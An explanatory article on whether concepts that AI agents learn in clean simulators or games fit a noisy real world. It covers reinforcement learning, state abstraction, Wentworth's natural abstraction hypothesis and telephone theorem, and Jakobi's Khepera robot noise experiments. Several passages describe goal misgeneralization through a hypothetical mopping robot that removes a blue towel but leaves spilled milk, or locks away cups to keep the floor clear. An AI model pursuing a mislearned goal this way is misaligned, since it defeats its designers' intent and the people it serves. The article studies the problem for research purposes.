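# Do concepts learned in clean simulated or game environments fit a noisy real world?

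## Training in simulation, and three ways a concept can fit the world

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly chooses actions in some setting, such as a building, a game or a company's software, based on what it has observed so far. Many agents learn in a game or a simulator (a program that imitates part of the world) and then operate somewhere less orderly. As an agent learns, it comes to treat some situations alike and others differently, in ways that earn it good scores in the simulator. Those groupings may not suit a real street or kitchen, where sensors fail and objects turn up that no programmer anticipated. If they don't, the agent may simply perform badly, or it may skilfully pursue a goal its designers never intended, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralization.

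### Why designers use simulators

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that takes many trials. A walking robot typically needs tens of millions of interactions before its gait is stable. On real hardware, that would take months of continuous operation, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), with parts wearing out and people standing by to set the robot upright. For hard problems in general, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the typical number of interactions in the billions, equivalent to many human lifetimes of experience.

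A physics simulator can run many copies of a robot at once, each faster than real time, and a robot that falls can be reset without needing repair. Simulation also keeps early mistakes from endangering people in driving or money in financial trading. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) counts this protection among the main benefits of simulated environments.

Automatic scoring is a less obvious advantage of simulation. The simulator stores the exact position of every object, so it can grade each attempt immediately, without a human judge. A game has its score built in. A real kitchen has no such record, so a person or a sensor has to check whether the floor is clean.

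The same reasons apply to agents built on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it. These agents often train in synthetic environments, which are artificial sets of tools, users and documents with automatic scoring. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) argues for web sandboxes and synthetic worlds on the same grounds of cost and scale.

Training in simulation would raise no problem if simulators were perfect. A perfect simulator is easy to write for chess or Go, because the rules fully define the game. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* assumes that for most real tasks a perfect simulator is prohibitively expensive, so the training environment will differ from the one where the system is used. Engineers call the resulting loss of performance the reality gap. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) notes that most reinforcement-learning research stays inside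 simulation and that researchers seldom report real-world results.

### How reinforcement learning works

In an invented example, a company trains a household robot to mop floors in a simulated kitchen. To save effort, the programmers draw every spill as a flat patch of the same shade of blue, which nothing else in the kitchen has.

The kitchen's *state* $s$ is everything relevant about it at a given moment, including where the robot, the chairs and the patches are. The robot receives an *observation* $o$, here a camera image, and chooses an *action* $a$, such as driving forward or lowering the mop. The *transition function* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to the new state $s'$. A *reward* $r$ is a number that scores the step, say 1 for each patch removed and 0 otherwise. The robot's *policy* is its learned rule for choosing actions from what it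 has observed.

Training consists of running the policy many times and adjusting it so that it collects more reward. The usual target is the expected value of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes early reward count for more than late reward. In an example from Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook-length overview, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. The robot therefore has a reason to be quick. Nothing in the formula mentions spills, cleanliness or the people who live in the house. Whatever the robot learns about those, it learns because it helped to raise this sum.

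Luo and colleagues separate the environment, meaning the states, actions and transitions, from the task, which includes the reward and the starting conditions. A robot can have many tasks in the same kitchen. The reverse case matters when the robot leaves the simulator, because the task, such as mopping up spills, stays the same while the kitchen changes.

A chess player sees the whole board. The mopping robot sees only what is in front of its camera, and this condition is *partial observability*. Murphy's description of the general case has two separate sources of randomness in it. With the notation slightly simplified, they are

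$$s_{t+1} = M(s_t, a_t, \epsilon_t), \qquad o_{t+1} = O(s_{t+1}, \eta_{t+1}).$$

The term $\epsilon$ stands for randomness in what happens (the mop skids), and $\eta$ for randomness in what the robot sees (the image is grainy). Both are *noise*, variation that the agent cannot predict. Partial observability is broader than noise, because even a perfectly sharp camera can't see behind the table. Murphy's example is a picture of a door, which could come from many places in a building, each calling for a different action. An agent in this position needs memory. A 1996 survey, also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that needs infinitely many steps, on average, to get from an office to a printer when it follows a fixed rule based only on its current observation.

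### What counts as a concept

A robot cannot learn a separate response to every possible camera image, so it has to treat many of them as the same. In reinforcement learning theory, this is called state abstraction, a function that maps the states of the world onto fewer abstract states. This may discard information, and *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats the choice of what to discard as the central question of the subject.

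The simplest abstraction is a yes-or-no function of the state, $c : S \to \{0, 1\}$. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies policies that consist of several such functions and a rule that picks the action from their answers alone. If these functions give the same answers in two states, the policy cannot treat those states differently. That is harmless as long as each action has nearly the same value in both states, meaning the total reward expected from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. For example, a mopping robot can safely ignore the colour of the chairs, but it will do much worse if it cannot tell a wet floor from a dry one.

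A *concept* is a distinction in an agent's internal model that the agent's behaviour depends on. The agent needs no word for it. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a study of the chess program AlphaZero, similarly treats a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and free of irrelevant information. For example, a person who knows what a beak is can use that knowledge to identify birds. A crude test for the mopping robot is to change only the colour of a patch. If the robot then drives past the patch, colour was part of the concept.

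Philosophers and psychologists often define concepts more strictly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes them as elements of deliberate conscious thought that a thinker can recombine, but notes that researchers who study animals often ask only whether behaviour generalizes across a whole category. The looser usage is enough here, because a robot can mop the wrong thing whether or not it thinks.

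The requirement of an internal distinction needs defending, since some philosophers hold that a concept is just an ability, such as the ability to tell cats from non-cats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) recounts Daniel Dennett's example of a chess computer. It may make good sense to describe the computer as thinking that one should get one's queen out early, even though its program contains no representation with that content. Dennett used the example against the view that thoughts are internal representations. The example also matters for studying trained agents, because behaviour in one setting can suggest a distinction that the agent does not contain, and this may become apparent only when the setting changes.

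Settings change, so a concept that works in only one is of little use. *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a paper on combat simulations, quotes the AI researchers Shanahan and Mitchell as saying that a concept must apply more widely than where it was learned. The obstacle is called *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in use. Sometimes only the frequencies change, as when spills become rarer. The harder case is a situation that had probability zero in training, such as a puddle of milk.

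### Four ways for an environment to be clean

Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, describe simulated data as typically clean and well structured, without the noise, variability and rare events of real data. "Clean" here covers several properties, and an environment can have any one of them without the others.

One difference from the real world is that the simulated kitchen has no randomness. A single pass of the mop always removes a patch, and the blue never flickers. If the programmers added camera grain and a mop that sometimes skids, the robot would learn to accept a slightly wider range of blues and to check its work.

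Variety is different from unpredictability. A thousand different kitchens can each be perfectly predictable once the robot is inside. Game designers create variety through procedural generation, in which an algorithm builds a new level from random numbers each time the agent starts, so the agent can't just memorize one layout.

After either change, blue and wet still always go together in the kitchen, which has no blue towel on the floor and no colourless puddle. Let $c$ be the concept "patch of this blue" and $c'$ the concept "spilled liquid", and suppose $c(s) = c'(s)$ in every state that has a positive probability in training. A policy that relies on $c$ then takes the same actions as one that relies on $c'$, and collects the same reward. Further training in that kitchen, or in a thousand more kitchens with blue spills, gives the robot no evidence for preferring one concept to the other.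 A single blue towel on the floor would provide that evidence. Without it, the outcome depends on which concept the learning algorithm finds first, and a single exact colour is very easy to find.

Finally, a simulator gives clean feedback. It scores every attempt immediately, based on the true state. An owner who glances in from the doorway may praise a floor with a puddle behind the table, or may say nothing. But the simulator's feedback is correct only about what the programmers chose to score, and *AI Agent Systems* warns that they can choose badly even in simulation.

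Because these properties can occur separately, evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. Adding sensor noise during training tests the effect of randomness. Researchers have to change the number of levels to study variety, break up a coincidence on purpose to study counterexamples, and corrupt or withhold the reward to study feedback. A robot that copes well with a grainy camera may still try to mop up the towel. Liu and David also caution that, even for a single property, artificial noise rarely captures the full complexity of real operating conditions.

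### Three senses of fit

Now the company sells the robot, and it rolls into a real kitchen with the concept "patch of this blue".

In the simulator the concept had *predictive fit*, because the robot could use it to predict correctly that mopping a patch would make it disappear. The concept predicts badly in the real kitchen. Coffee is brown, milk is white, and water takes the colour of the tiles beneath it, while the towel is still there however much the robot mops.

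It also lacks *boundary fit*, which means including and excluding the same things people do. People count clear water as a spill, but not the towel. They also don't count the water in the dog's bowl, because of what the bowl is for, which no camera image shows.

The third sense is *goal fit*, which is whether the goal the robot learned matches what its designers wanted. They wanted a floor without spills. If training has given the robot the goal "no blue patches" instead, a capable robot in this house will remove the blue towel and leave the spilled milk.

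All three kinds of fit fail in this example, but one can fail without another. Suppose the robot had instead learned the concept "place where my wheels slip". This predicts very well in every kitchen, but it includes polished tiles and ice cubes and leaves out spilled jam, so its boundary differs from that of the human concept. Or suppose the robot sorts spills from everything else exactly as its owner would, but still expects each of them to vanish in one pass. It would correctly classify spilled honey as a spill but wrongly predict how easily it wipes up. That error is in what the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls a "conception", the stored information that a thinker uses to reason about things. The encyclopedia reserves "concept" for the representation that refers to them.

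Goal fit can fail even when the other two kinds of fit hold. A robot that recognizes every spill and knows how each one behaves could keep the floor free of spills by locking away the cups, but its designers wanted a pleasant kitchen that people could use. Nobody drank anything in the simulation, so the two goals never conflicted.

*The Pointers Problem*, an essay on human values, describes a related difficulty. People's wishes concern things in their own model of the world, and what they can see is only partial evidence of those things. In the essay's example, an AI shows someone pictures of two possible worlds, in one of which a genocide is taking place far away. The person would much prefer the world without it, but may rank the two alike because the pictures don't reveal it. Similarly, an owner who grades photographs of the kitchen floor would miss a puddle under the fridge.

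A goal can also fit without following the boundaries of human concepts. Suppose the robot's concept is "anything the mop lifts", which groups milk with crumbs and muddy footprints. People have no word for that class, and a child asked to point out the spills would choose a different set of things. But a floor free of everything in the class may still be just what the designers wanted.

Whether a concept fits, in any of these senses, also depends on where it is used. The original concept would work perfectly well in a laundry where the only liquid that ever reaches the floor is a blue detergent and nothing else is blue. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) use the title phrase for the ability to carry a concept or a goal safely from the context that defined it into a more general one. How hard this is may depend on the sense of fit, because the failures are discovered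 in different ways. A robot that keeps learning after delivery can discover from its own camera that the towel never disappears. If it draws the line between spills and other things differently from its owner, this will be discovered only if someone compares the two. To notice that the robot is working towards the wrong goal, someone has to know what the designers wanted, which the robot's observations and rewards may not reveal.

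## Why noise affects which concepts are worth having

A concept that works in one setting can fail in another for many reasons, including a difference in the amount of noise. According to a theory by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, noise wipes out most of the detail about a system before that detail can affect anything far away, and a useful concept summarizes the little that survives.

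The molecules in a box of gas collide constantly. Soon nobody could work out where any one of them began, and even a precise measurement of one molecule's path would be useless a moment later. But the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay the same. In *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth argues that people describe a gas by such quantities because they still help with predictions much later.

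### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth extends this idea from gases to concepts in general. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* has three parts. First, a short summary of a physical system usually contains nearly everything relevant to predicting its distant effects. Second, everyday concepts, such as "tree", are mostly summaries of this sort. Third, many other kinds of mind, including trained neural networks, will learn to use roughly the same concepts.

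In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an AXRP podcast interview by the AI researcher Daniel Filan, Wentworth illustrates the first part with a water bottle. The bottle has a huge number of particles, but because it is solid, six numbers are enough to specify its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid.

Some evidence for the hypothesis comes from how quickly people learn words. A baby can learn "apple" from one or two examples. By Wentworth's rough count, there are $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ ways to divide all possible images into apples and non-apples, so a learner with no preference for particular groupings would need an impossible number of examples. Something must narrow the choice, and Wentworth proposes that structure in the world does so. The example doesn't settle the matter, because the preference could also come from the brain that evolution gave all babies.

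If the hypothesis holds, a mopping robot and its owner should tend to agree about what a spill is, even if nobody taught the robot the word. The question here is whether they would still agree if the robot had learned in a simulator.

### The telephone theorem

In the game of telephone, each player whispers a message to the next. The words usually get lost along the way, but rough features such as the message's length may survive, because players pass them on fairly reliably. Wentworth claims that in a long enough line, all information disappears unless the players pass it on almost perfectly.

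Physical influence works in much the same way, since it has to travel through whatever lies in between. When someone measures a toaster's temperature from across the room, the signal passes through many layers of air, each of which adds a little noise.

To put this precisely, let $M_0$ be the original message and $M_1, M_2, \dots$ the later versions, each of which depends on the earlier ones only through the version just before it. The *mutual information* $I(M_0; M_n)$ measures, in bits, how much hearing version $n$ reduces a listener's uncertainty about the original. No step can add information about the original, so

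$$I(M_0; M_1) \ge I(M_0; M_2) \ge I(M_0; M_3) \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

A sequence that starts at a finite value, never rises and never falls below zero must level off, so each step far down the line loses almost no information about the original message. Let $f_n(M_n) = P(M_0 \mid M_n)$, the probabilities that player $n$ should assign to the possible original messages after hearing $M_n$. This function keeps everything in $M_n$ that bears on the original. The telephone theorem is that the difference between $f_n(M_n)$ and $f_{n+1}(M_{n+1})$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so neighbouring players late in the line have almost the same beliefs about the first message. Wentworth calls the quantity they share a *deterministic constraint*, and the energy of the gas is an example.

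The theorem is weaker than the examples suggest. It doesn't imply that the surviving information is compact, or that a person would recognize it as a concept. A commenter on the post calls the mathematics "pretty tautological". The theorem describes whatever information is left after the noise, so it also holds in a line of perfect players, where the whole message survives forever.

### One bit and ten steps

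A small calculation gives a sense of the sizes involved. Suppose one bit, such as whether a lamp is on, passes through ten steps, and each step flips it with probability $p = 0.1$. After $n$ steps, the chance that the bit differs from the original is

$$q_n = \frac{1 - (1 - 2p)^n}{2},$$

which comes to 0.446 after ten steps. Anyone who guesses the original from the final bit will be right only 55% of the time. The surviving information is $1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$, or about 0.008 bits.

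Suppose the world instead holds three copies of the bit. At each step, noise flips each copy independently with probability 0.1, and then a majority vote resets all three. The vote goes wrong only if at least two copies flip in the same step, which has probability $3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028$. After ten steps, a guess is right 78% of the time and about 0.24 bits remain, 29 times as much as with one copy.

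| Chance of a flip at each step | Bits surviving with one copy | Bits surviving with three copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

With no flips, both arrive intact. In the first row, an agent that had to choose which to rely on would have a strong reason to prefer the three copies. It would have a weaker reason in the second row and none in the last.

Some information is repeated across many parts of a physical system. The speed of a spinning gear can be worked out from any patch of its metal, but the jiggling of one atom can't be worked out from a patch on the opposite side. *What is it that makes the concept of “pencil” a good abstraction?* builds on this to define good abstractions as highly redundant information, and argues that this definition picks out the same summaries as the telephone theorem.

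Three copies only delay the loss. After 100 steps, less than a hundred-thousandth of a bit remains. For information to last indefinitely, the number of copies has to keep growing, as in an example from *The Telephone Theorem*. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a first piece, throws the first away, then cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. Each cut adds an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$. Because the number of strings doubles each time, the errors increasingly cancel, and the average length differs from the original with variance $\sigma^2/2 + \sigma^2/4 + \dots$, which never exceeds $\sigma^2$. If a single string were copied repeatedly, the variance would grow without limit. But a robot in a kitchen doesn't need information to last forever. The difference between 0.24 bits and 0.008 is already large at the distances that matter to it, and the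 theorem doesn't cover those distances because it concerns the infinite limit.

### What this implies for clean training

The last row of the table describes a clean simulator. A learner raises its score by relying on any detail that helps it predict or control what happens next. In a noisy world, fragile details help little, so learners that depend on them do worse than learners that depend on robust features. Without noise, fragile details work as well as robust features, so dropping them doesn't raise the score. An agent trained in a clean simulator may therefore keep concepts it would have lost in a noisy world.

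In a real kitchen, the exact shade of a spill on camera varies with the lamp, the time of day and the smears on the lens. The simulator gives the same colour value every time, so the mopping robot can base its whole concept of a spill on that value without making mistakes in simulation.

This is an inference from Wentworth's theory, not a result within it. *The Telephone Theorem* is about physical systems and doesn't discuss agents trained in simulators. Wentworth comes closest in the AXRP interview, explaining that a mind could behave optimally without any natural abstractions. It could encrypt everything on the way in and decrypt it on the way out, so that everything in between looks like pure noise. Wentworth expects the pressure towards natural abstractions to come partly from robustness, meaning that a strategy still works when the data change a little, and a clean simulator removes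 much of that pressure.

A toy model in *Natural Abstraction* shows that a small failure rate can change which feature of a situation an agent should encode. The agent sees two independent features, one with four possible values and one with five, and can pass only a limited number of different messages to the part of itself that acts. Actions that depend on the four-valued feature fail 1% of the time, while actions that depend on the five-valued feature never fail. The better feature to encode depends on how many messages the agent has. With four, it should encode the four-valued feature, which lets it succeed 99% of the time, compared with 80% for the five-valued feature. With five, it should switch entirely to the five-valued feature and succeed every time. If the 1% failure rate is set to zero, the agent with five messages can do equally well with either feature.

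One reason for caution about the inference is that learning algorithms are biased toward some concepts even without noise. Filan mentions a finding that neural networks can memorize images made of random pixels with random labels, but take longer than they do with real images. If unnatural concepts are harder to find, a network may settle on robust ones in a clean world too. This doesn't help much with the mopping robot, because its exact shade of blue is also easy to find.

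Noise also removes only fragile details, and misleading details can be robust. If every spill in training is blue, for instance, adding camera grain won't help the mopping robot recognize spilled milk. A better choice of concepts also may not lead to a better score. MIT News' *New training approach could help AI perform better* describes agents that trained with less noise and sometimes did better in noisy tests.

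### Is a deterministic world free of noise?

Filan raised a difficulty for the whole account, since it is unclear where noise would come from if physics is deterministic, with each state of the universe fixing the next. The answer matters for simulators because many of them are deterministic too. If a deterministic physical world can still favour robust concepts, perhaps a deterministic game can as well.

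Wentworth replied with the example of billiards, where each collision roughly doubles any error in an observer's estimate of a ball's direction. Two starting positions that differ by a nanometre look the same to a person with a ruler, but after enough collisions they lead to completely different arrangements of the balls. The balls themselves lose no information. The observer is uncertain because many different states of the table look the same to them. According to Wentworth, better rulers won't fully solve this, because the observer is part of the world and has too few atoms to store the state of everything else.

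*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the table's disks, so an uncertainty the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces. *Maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* applies the same reasoning to a gas of hard balls and concludes that even a superintelligence would predict the gas just as a human scientist does, by tracking the energy and treating the rest as random.

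A deterministic world can still be noisy for the agents in it, but chaos only enlarges errors that already exist. A simulated pinball machine can give the agent exact coordinates and launch every ball from the same spot. The same button presses at the same moments will then produce the same game, however chaotic the physics, so the agent could memorize the presses.

Other games have only some sources of uncertainty. Poker has hidden cards, so players must reason about what they can't see. In chess, both players see the whole board and every move does exactly what the rules prescribe. But the opponent's choices are still uncertain, and there are too many continuations to calculate, so summaries are still worth having. For example, players' ratings can predict the result of a game between two experts better than a weaker player can by working through the moves. These summaries are about chess,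 though, and *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* points out that nobody would have a use for the concept of a pawn without first wanting to play the game.

Memory can differ just as sharply. Wentworth's argument about atoms depends on the observer being much smaller than its world, but in a video game the observer can be the larger of the two. The Atari 2600, a console whose games researchers often use to train agents, had 128 bytes of working memory. A network with millions of adjustable numbers is far larger than the changing part of that world, so it has room for details that a person would have to discard. Agents that learned Atari Pong, for example, came to rely on the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball by a fixed rule.

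Designers can add uncertainty to a clean game or simulation. *STORI* (2025), a benchmark for agents in random environments, distinguishes between corrupted actions, random events, gradual changes in how the environment works, and missing information. Calling a game "deterministic" or "noisy" is therefore too coarse. The concern that concepts learned in a game won't fit a noisy world is strongest when the agent sees everything, always starts from the same place and has more memory than it needs.

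### Concepts that depend on the observer

Some critics of Wentworth's hypothesis think that shared concepts come mainly from similarities between observers. If one agent has a colour camera and another has a black-and-white one, only the first will form a concept of blue. Differences in goals can also lead agents to form different concepts. For example, suppose agents can turn each pixel in a six-by-six grid black or white. One agent earns points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. If its memory is limited, it will probably learn to distinguish top from bottom. Another agent earns points for a black square in the centre and a white rim, and it will distinguish centre from rim. The two agents have the same world and the same sensors, but neither has any use for the other's concept. A third agent with plenty of memory could store a separate rule for each of the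 36 pixels and need no concept.

Defenders reply that they expect convergence only among minds with similar experience. Wentworth gives the example of people who have always lived on a tropical island. They may have no concept of snow, but they would immediately recognize it as a kind of thing if they travelled somewhere snowy. On this view, a roughly discrete set of concepts is available in the environment, and an agent's experience and goals determine which ones it learns. Critics answer that the hypothesis becomes trivial if it requires too much similarity, since identical agents in identical worlds would obviously agree.

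*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* takes a position in between. It suggests that once a system can reliably identify ordinary objects, such as dogs, its concepts of them are fairly unlikely to diverge from human ones, because there may be no better way to identify them than the one people use. It predicts much more divergence in theoretical physics and in concepts invented for a special purpose.

The snow example does little to settle the case of the clean simulator. A simulated kitchen is not similar to a real one in the way the defence requires, so the hypothesis gives no assurance that a robot trained in the first will share concepts with a person from the second. The islanders also have no existing concept that would interfere with learning about snow, whereas the mopping robot has already learned "patch of this blue" instead of "spilled liquid" and earned perfect scores with it. If the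 manufacturer freezes the robot's policy before delivery, encountering spilled milk won't change the concept. A robot that keeps learning could do better, but only with feedback about the milk.

### Natural latents and tests on real networks

More recent theory gives exact conditions under which two agents must share a concept. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an overview of the field, lists a paper by Wentworth and David Lorell, *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies*. A latent variable is something that a model infers and does not observe directly. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be observations of two separate patches of a spinning gear, and let $\Lambda$ be the gear's speed. In the simplest version, $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

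- **Mediation:** for someone who knows $\Lambda$, observing $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$.
- **Redundancy:** either $X_1$ or $X_2$ is enough on its own to work out $\Lambda$.

Suppose another agent explains the same observations with a different variable, $\Lambda'$, which also satisfies mediation. Then $\Lambda'$ must contain all the information in $\Lambda$. By redundancy, $\Lambda = g(X_1) = h(X_2)$ for some functions $g$ and $h$. By mediation, the two patches are independent given $\Lambda'$, so $g(X_1)$ and $h(X_2)$ are too. But these are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Therefore $\Lambda'$ determines $\Lambda$, which here is the gear's speed, even if the second agent thinks about the gear quite differently.

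The result assumes that both agents make the same predictions about what they will observe, but a robot from the simulator and a person in a real kitchen make different ones. "This exact blue" is a natural latent in the simulated kitchen. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the colours of the left and right halves of a floor patch, which is either that blue or the colour of bare floor. Either half reveals which colour the patch is, and once that is known, neither half gives any more information about the other. The theorem implies that a second learner in the same simulator would share the concept, but it does not show whether the concept will pick out spills anywhere else.

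A comment on *Natural latents*, a post about these ideas, raises the more basic concern that the theory seems to start from the premise that dogs are things and work backwards, whereas thermodynamics started from an observation about heat and arrived at its concepts later.

The evidence on whether trained networks converge in practice is mixed. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola propose that networks are converging on a shared model of reality. They gave different networks the same items and compared which items each network represented as most alike. More capable vision networks agreed more with one another, and better language models agreed more with vision networks. But agreement between language and vision reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that is strong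 or weak.

Other comparisons have found clear differences. McCoy, Min and Linzen reported in 2019 that separate training runs of the language model BERT generalized differently to new tasks. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found that networks trained on small problems in abstract algebra developed different internal representations even when they had the same design and saw the same data in the same order.

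Huh and colleagues measured agreement between networks trained on photographs and text, which are records of the same noisy world. Their result is weak evidence about a network trained only in a simulator. A more direct test would train the same kind of agent in clean and noisy versions of one environment and compare what each learned.

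## Training without noise compared with training under noise

Even in a very small world, noise can make a new distinction worth learning. Suppose an agent can walk to a goal by a ten-step route along the edge of a cliff or a fourteen-step route further inland. The reward is +20 for reaching the goal, −1 for each step, and −100 for a fall, which ends the walk.

If the agent never slips, the edge route is worth 20 − 10 = 10 and the inland route is worth 20 − 14 = 6, so the agent should walk along the edge. It has to learn that stepping off the cliff is bad, but it doesn't need to distinguish squares near the edge from squares far from it, because a square's value depends only on how many steps remain.

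Now suppose the ground is slippery, and each step along the edge carries a 10% chance of a fall. The agent completes all ten steps with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.349$, so it falls 65% of the time. It takes 6.51 steps on average before it either arrives or falls, which makes the edge route worth

$$20(0.349) - 6.51 - 100(0.651) \approx -65.$$

The inland route is still worth 6. The slips alone have made whether the agent is near the edge the most important distinction in this world. Even rare slips are enough, because the inland route becomes better once the chance of a fall passes about 0.35% per step. An agent trained without slips and then moved to the slippery cliff with a frozen policy would keep walking along the edge.

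Agents also add some noise themselves, because they try random actions while they learn. Whether this teaches them to keep away from the cliff edge depends on the algorithm. Q-learning, a standard method, values a square by the best action available there, so it would still favour the edge. SARSA, a closely related method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, including random ones, so it can learn to keep away from the edge even in a world with no slips.

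### Thirty evolved robots

In 1992, the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that programs that worked well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones, partly because real sensors don't return clean readings. *Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) tested how much noise a simulator needs.

The researchers built a simulator of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across, and based its equations on measurements of the real robot's motors and sensors. They evolved small neural networks to control the robot, starting with random networks, scoring each one on the task, and making new ones by combining and mutating the better scorers. One task was to drive quickly around a small arena without hitting its walls or four cardboard cylinders. The other was to find a desk lamp.

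The researchers evolved networks in a simulator with no noise, with the amount of noise measured on the real Khepera robot, or with double that amount. They did five runs for each task at each noise level, 30 in all. They then copied the evolved networks to the real robot and gave each network two marks out of 10, one for the quality of its behaviour in simulation and one for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulation.

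| Task | Noise in simulator | Mean quality in simulation | Mean match with real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Avoiding obstacles | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Avoiding obstacles | Doubled | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Seeking light | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Seeking light | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Seeking light | Doubled | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The measured amount of noise gave the best results in every comparison, but the evidence is weak because each mean comes from five runs and the researchers scored their own robots by eye. A single run can also change a mean a lot. Among the light seekers with doubled noise, the match scores range from 2 to 7. Without the run that scored 2, their mean would be 6.25, higher than the mean for no noise.

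The individual failures are more informative than the averages. One network trained in the noise-free simulator avoided obstacles by always turning exactly ninety degrees. The simulated robot scored well by circling the room indefinitely, and on that path the network never had to respond to anything on one side of the robot. The real Khepera robot never turns exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off the circuit and hit objects on that side.

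The light seeker that scored 2 had the opposite problem. It used two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors received slightly too little light to turn the wheels. In the simulator with doubled noise, random fluctuations often pushed both readings over the threshold at once, and the robot moved forward. The real sensors had too little noise for this, so the robot jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp, and sometimes backed into the wall.

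Jakobi and colleagues also offered an explanation for the differences in quality. Each score came from only two trials with random starts. Without noise, evolution could produce hit-or-miss strategies that did extremely well from some starting positions and terribly from others. With too much noise, the same network could get very different scores on two identical tests, so it was hard to select the better networks.

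### Two ways to measure the gap

A controller can behave the same way in simulation and reality without doing its task well. The researchers could see no difference between one light seeker's behaviour in the two settings and gave it 10 for match, but only 5 for behaviour. Two years later, Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, dropped the comparison with simulation and defined a controller as crossing the reality gap if it reliably does its task on the real robot, however it behaved in the simulator. This definition is more useful to someone who needs a working robot, while the older one shows whether the simulator's predictions can be trusted.

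Whether sensors share noise can matter as well as how much noise there is. Simulators of the time usually gave each sensor independent noise. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, recorded two light sensors an inch apart and found that their readings often rose and fell together, with a correlation of 98% in a dim room. Meeden then evolved light-following controllers in simulation with and without shared noise, and continued their evolution on a real Khepera robot. At a noise level of 5%, the controllers that began with shared noise finished with a better average score, 0.795 against 0.763. At 10% there was little difference.

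Meeden also repeated the prevailing advice that too much noise is better than too little, because learning algorithms can take advantage of false regularities. The 1995 results don't settle this, since doubled noise gave a better match than no noise for obstacle avoidance but a slightly worse one for light seeking.

### The envelope of noise

In a 1997 paper, Jakobi proposed a way to build simulators that doesn't depend on getting the noise exactly right. In this approach, a simulator has to be accurate only about the things that the controller relies on. The *base set* is Jakobi's term for the interactions that the designer chooses to model. A simulator also contains *implementation aspects*, which are details that have no basis in reality but need some value for the program to run. In the simulated kitchen, the way a mop picks up liquid could belong to the base set, while the exact shade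 of blue would be an implementation aspect.

The method has three steps:

1. Choose a base set that is sufficient for the task, and model it.
2. Change every implementation aspect at random from one trial to the next, by so much that no controller can score reliably if it depends on one.
3. Change the base set slightly from trial to trial as well, so that controllers learn to tolerate the simulator's inaccuracies.

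The changes have to come between trials. In the 1995 experiment, the extra noise was present throughout every trial, so the light seeker's jittering strategy could depend on it. If the noise level had varied from trial to trial, that strategy would often have failed in simulation too.

Much of what Jakobi calls noise is variety, because each random value stays fixed throughout a trial. The second step also provides counterexamples. For example, if a simulator gave spills a new colour in every trial, the mopping robot could not use "patch of this blue" to recognise them.

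Jakobi tested the method on a T-shaped maze. A Khepera robot drove down a corridor, passed a light on its left or right, and had to turn to the same side at the junction. The simulator took about 300 lines of code and contained no junction. When the simulated robot reached the end of the first corridor, the program turned it ninety degrees and placed it in the middle of a second corridor. This left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening, so the program made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall arbitrary and changed them from trial to trial. A network evolved in this simulator made the correct turn in all 60 trials on the real robot, in corridors of three widths.

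In the second, harder test, a robot with a camera had to steer towards a white triangle rather than a white square, under lamps that flashed on and off at different rates. The simulator gave the white shapes brighter pixels than the dark walls and made nearly everything else about the image unreliable. The real robot succeeded in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with it on the left.

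Earlier controllers for this task had evolved on the real machine. They were about 80% reliable under suitable lighting, could fail if someone opened the blinds, and failed completely under the flashing lamps. Training in the real world evidently doesn't prevent a narrow concept if all the training happens in one room with steady lights. However, the comparison isn't controlled, because Jakobi also changed the type of network. The older type had repeatedly failed to produce reliable controllers when evolved under so much variation.

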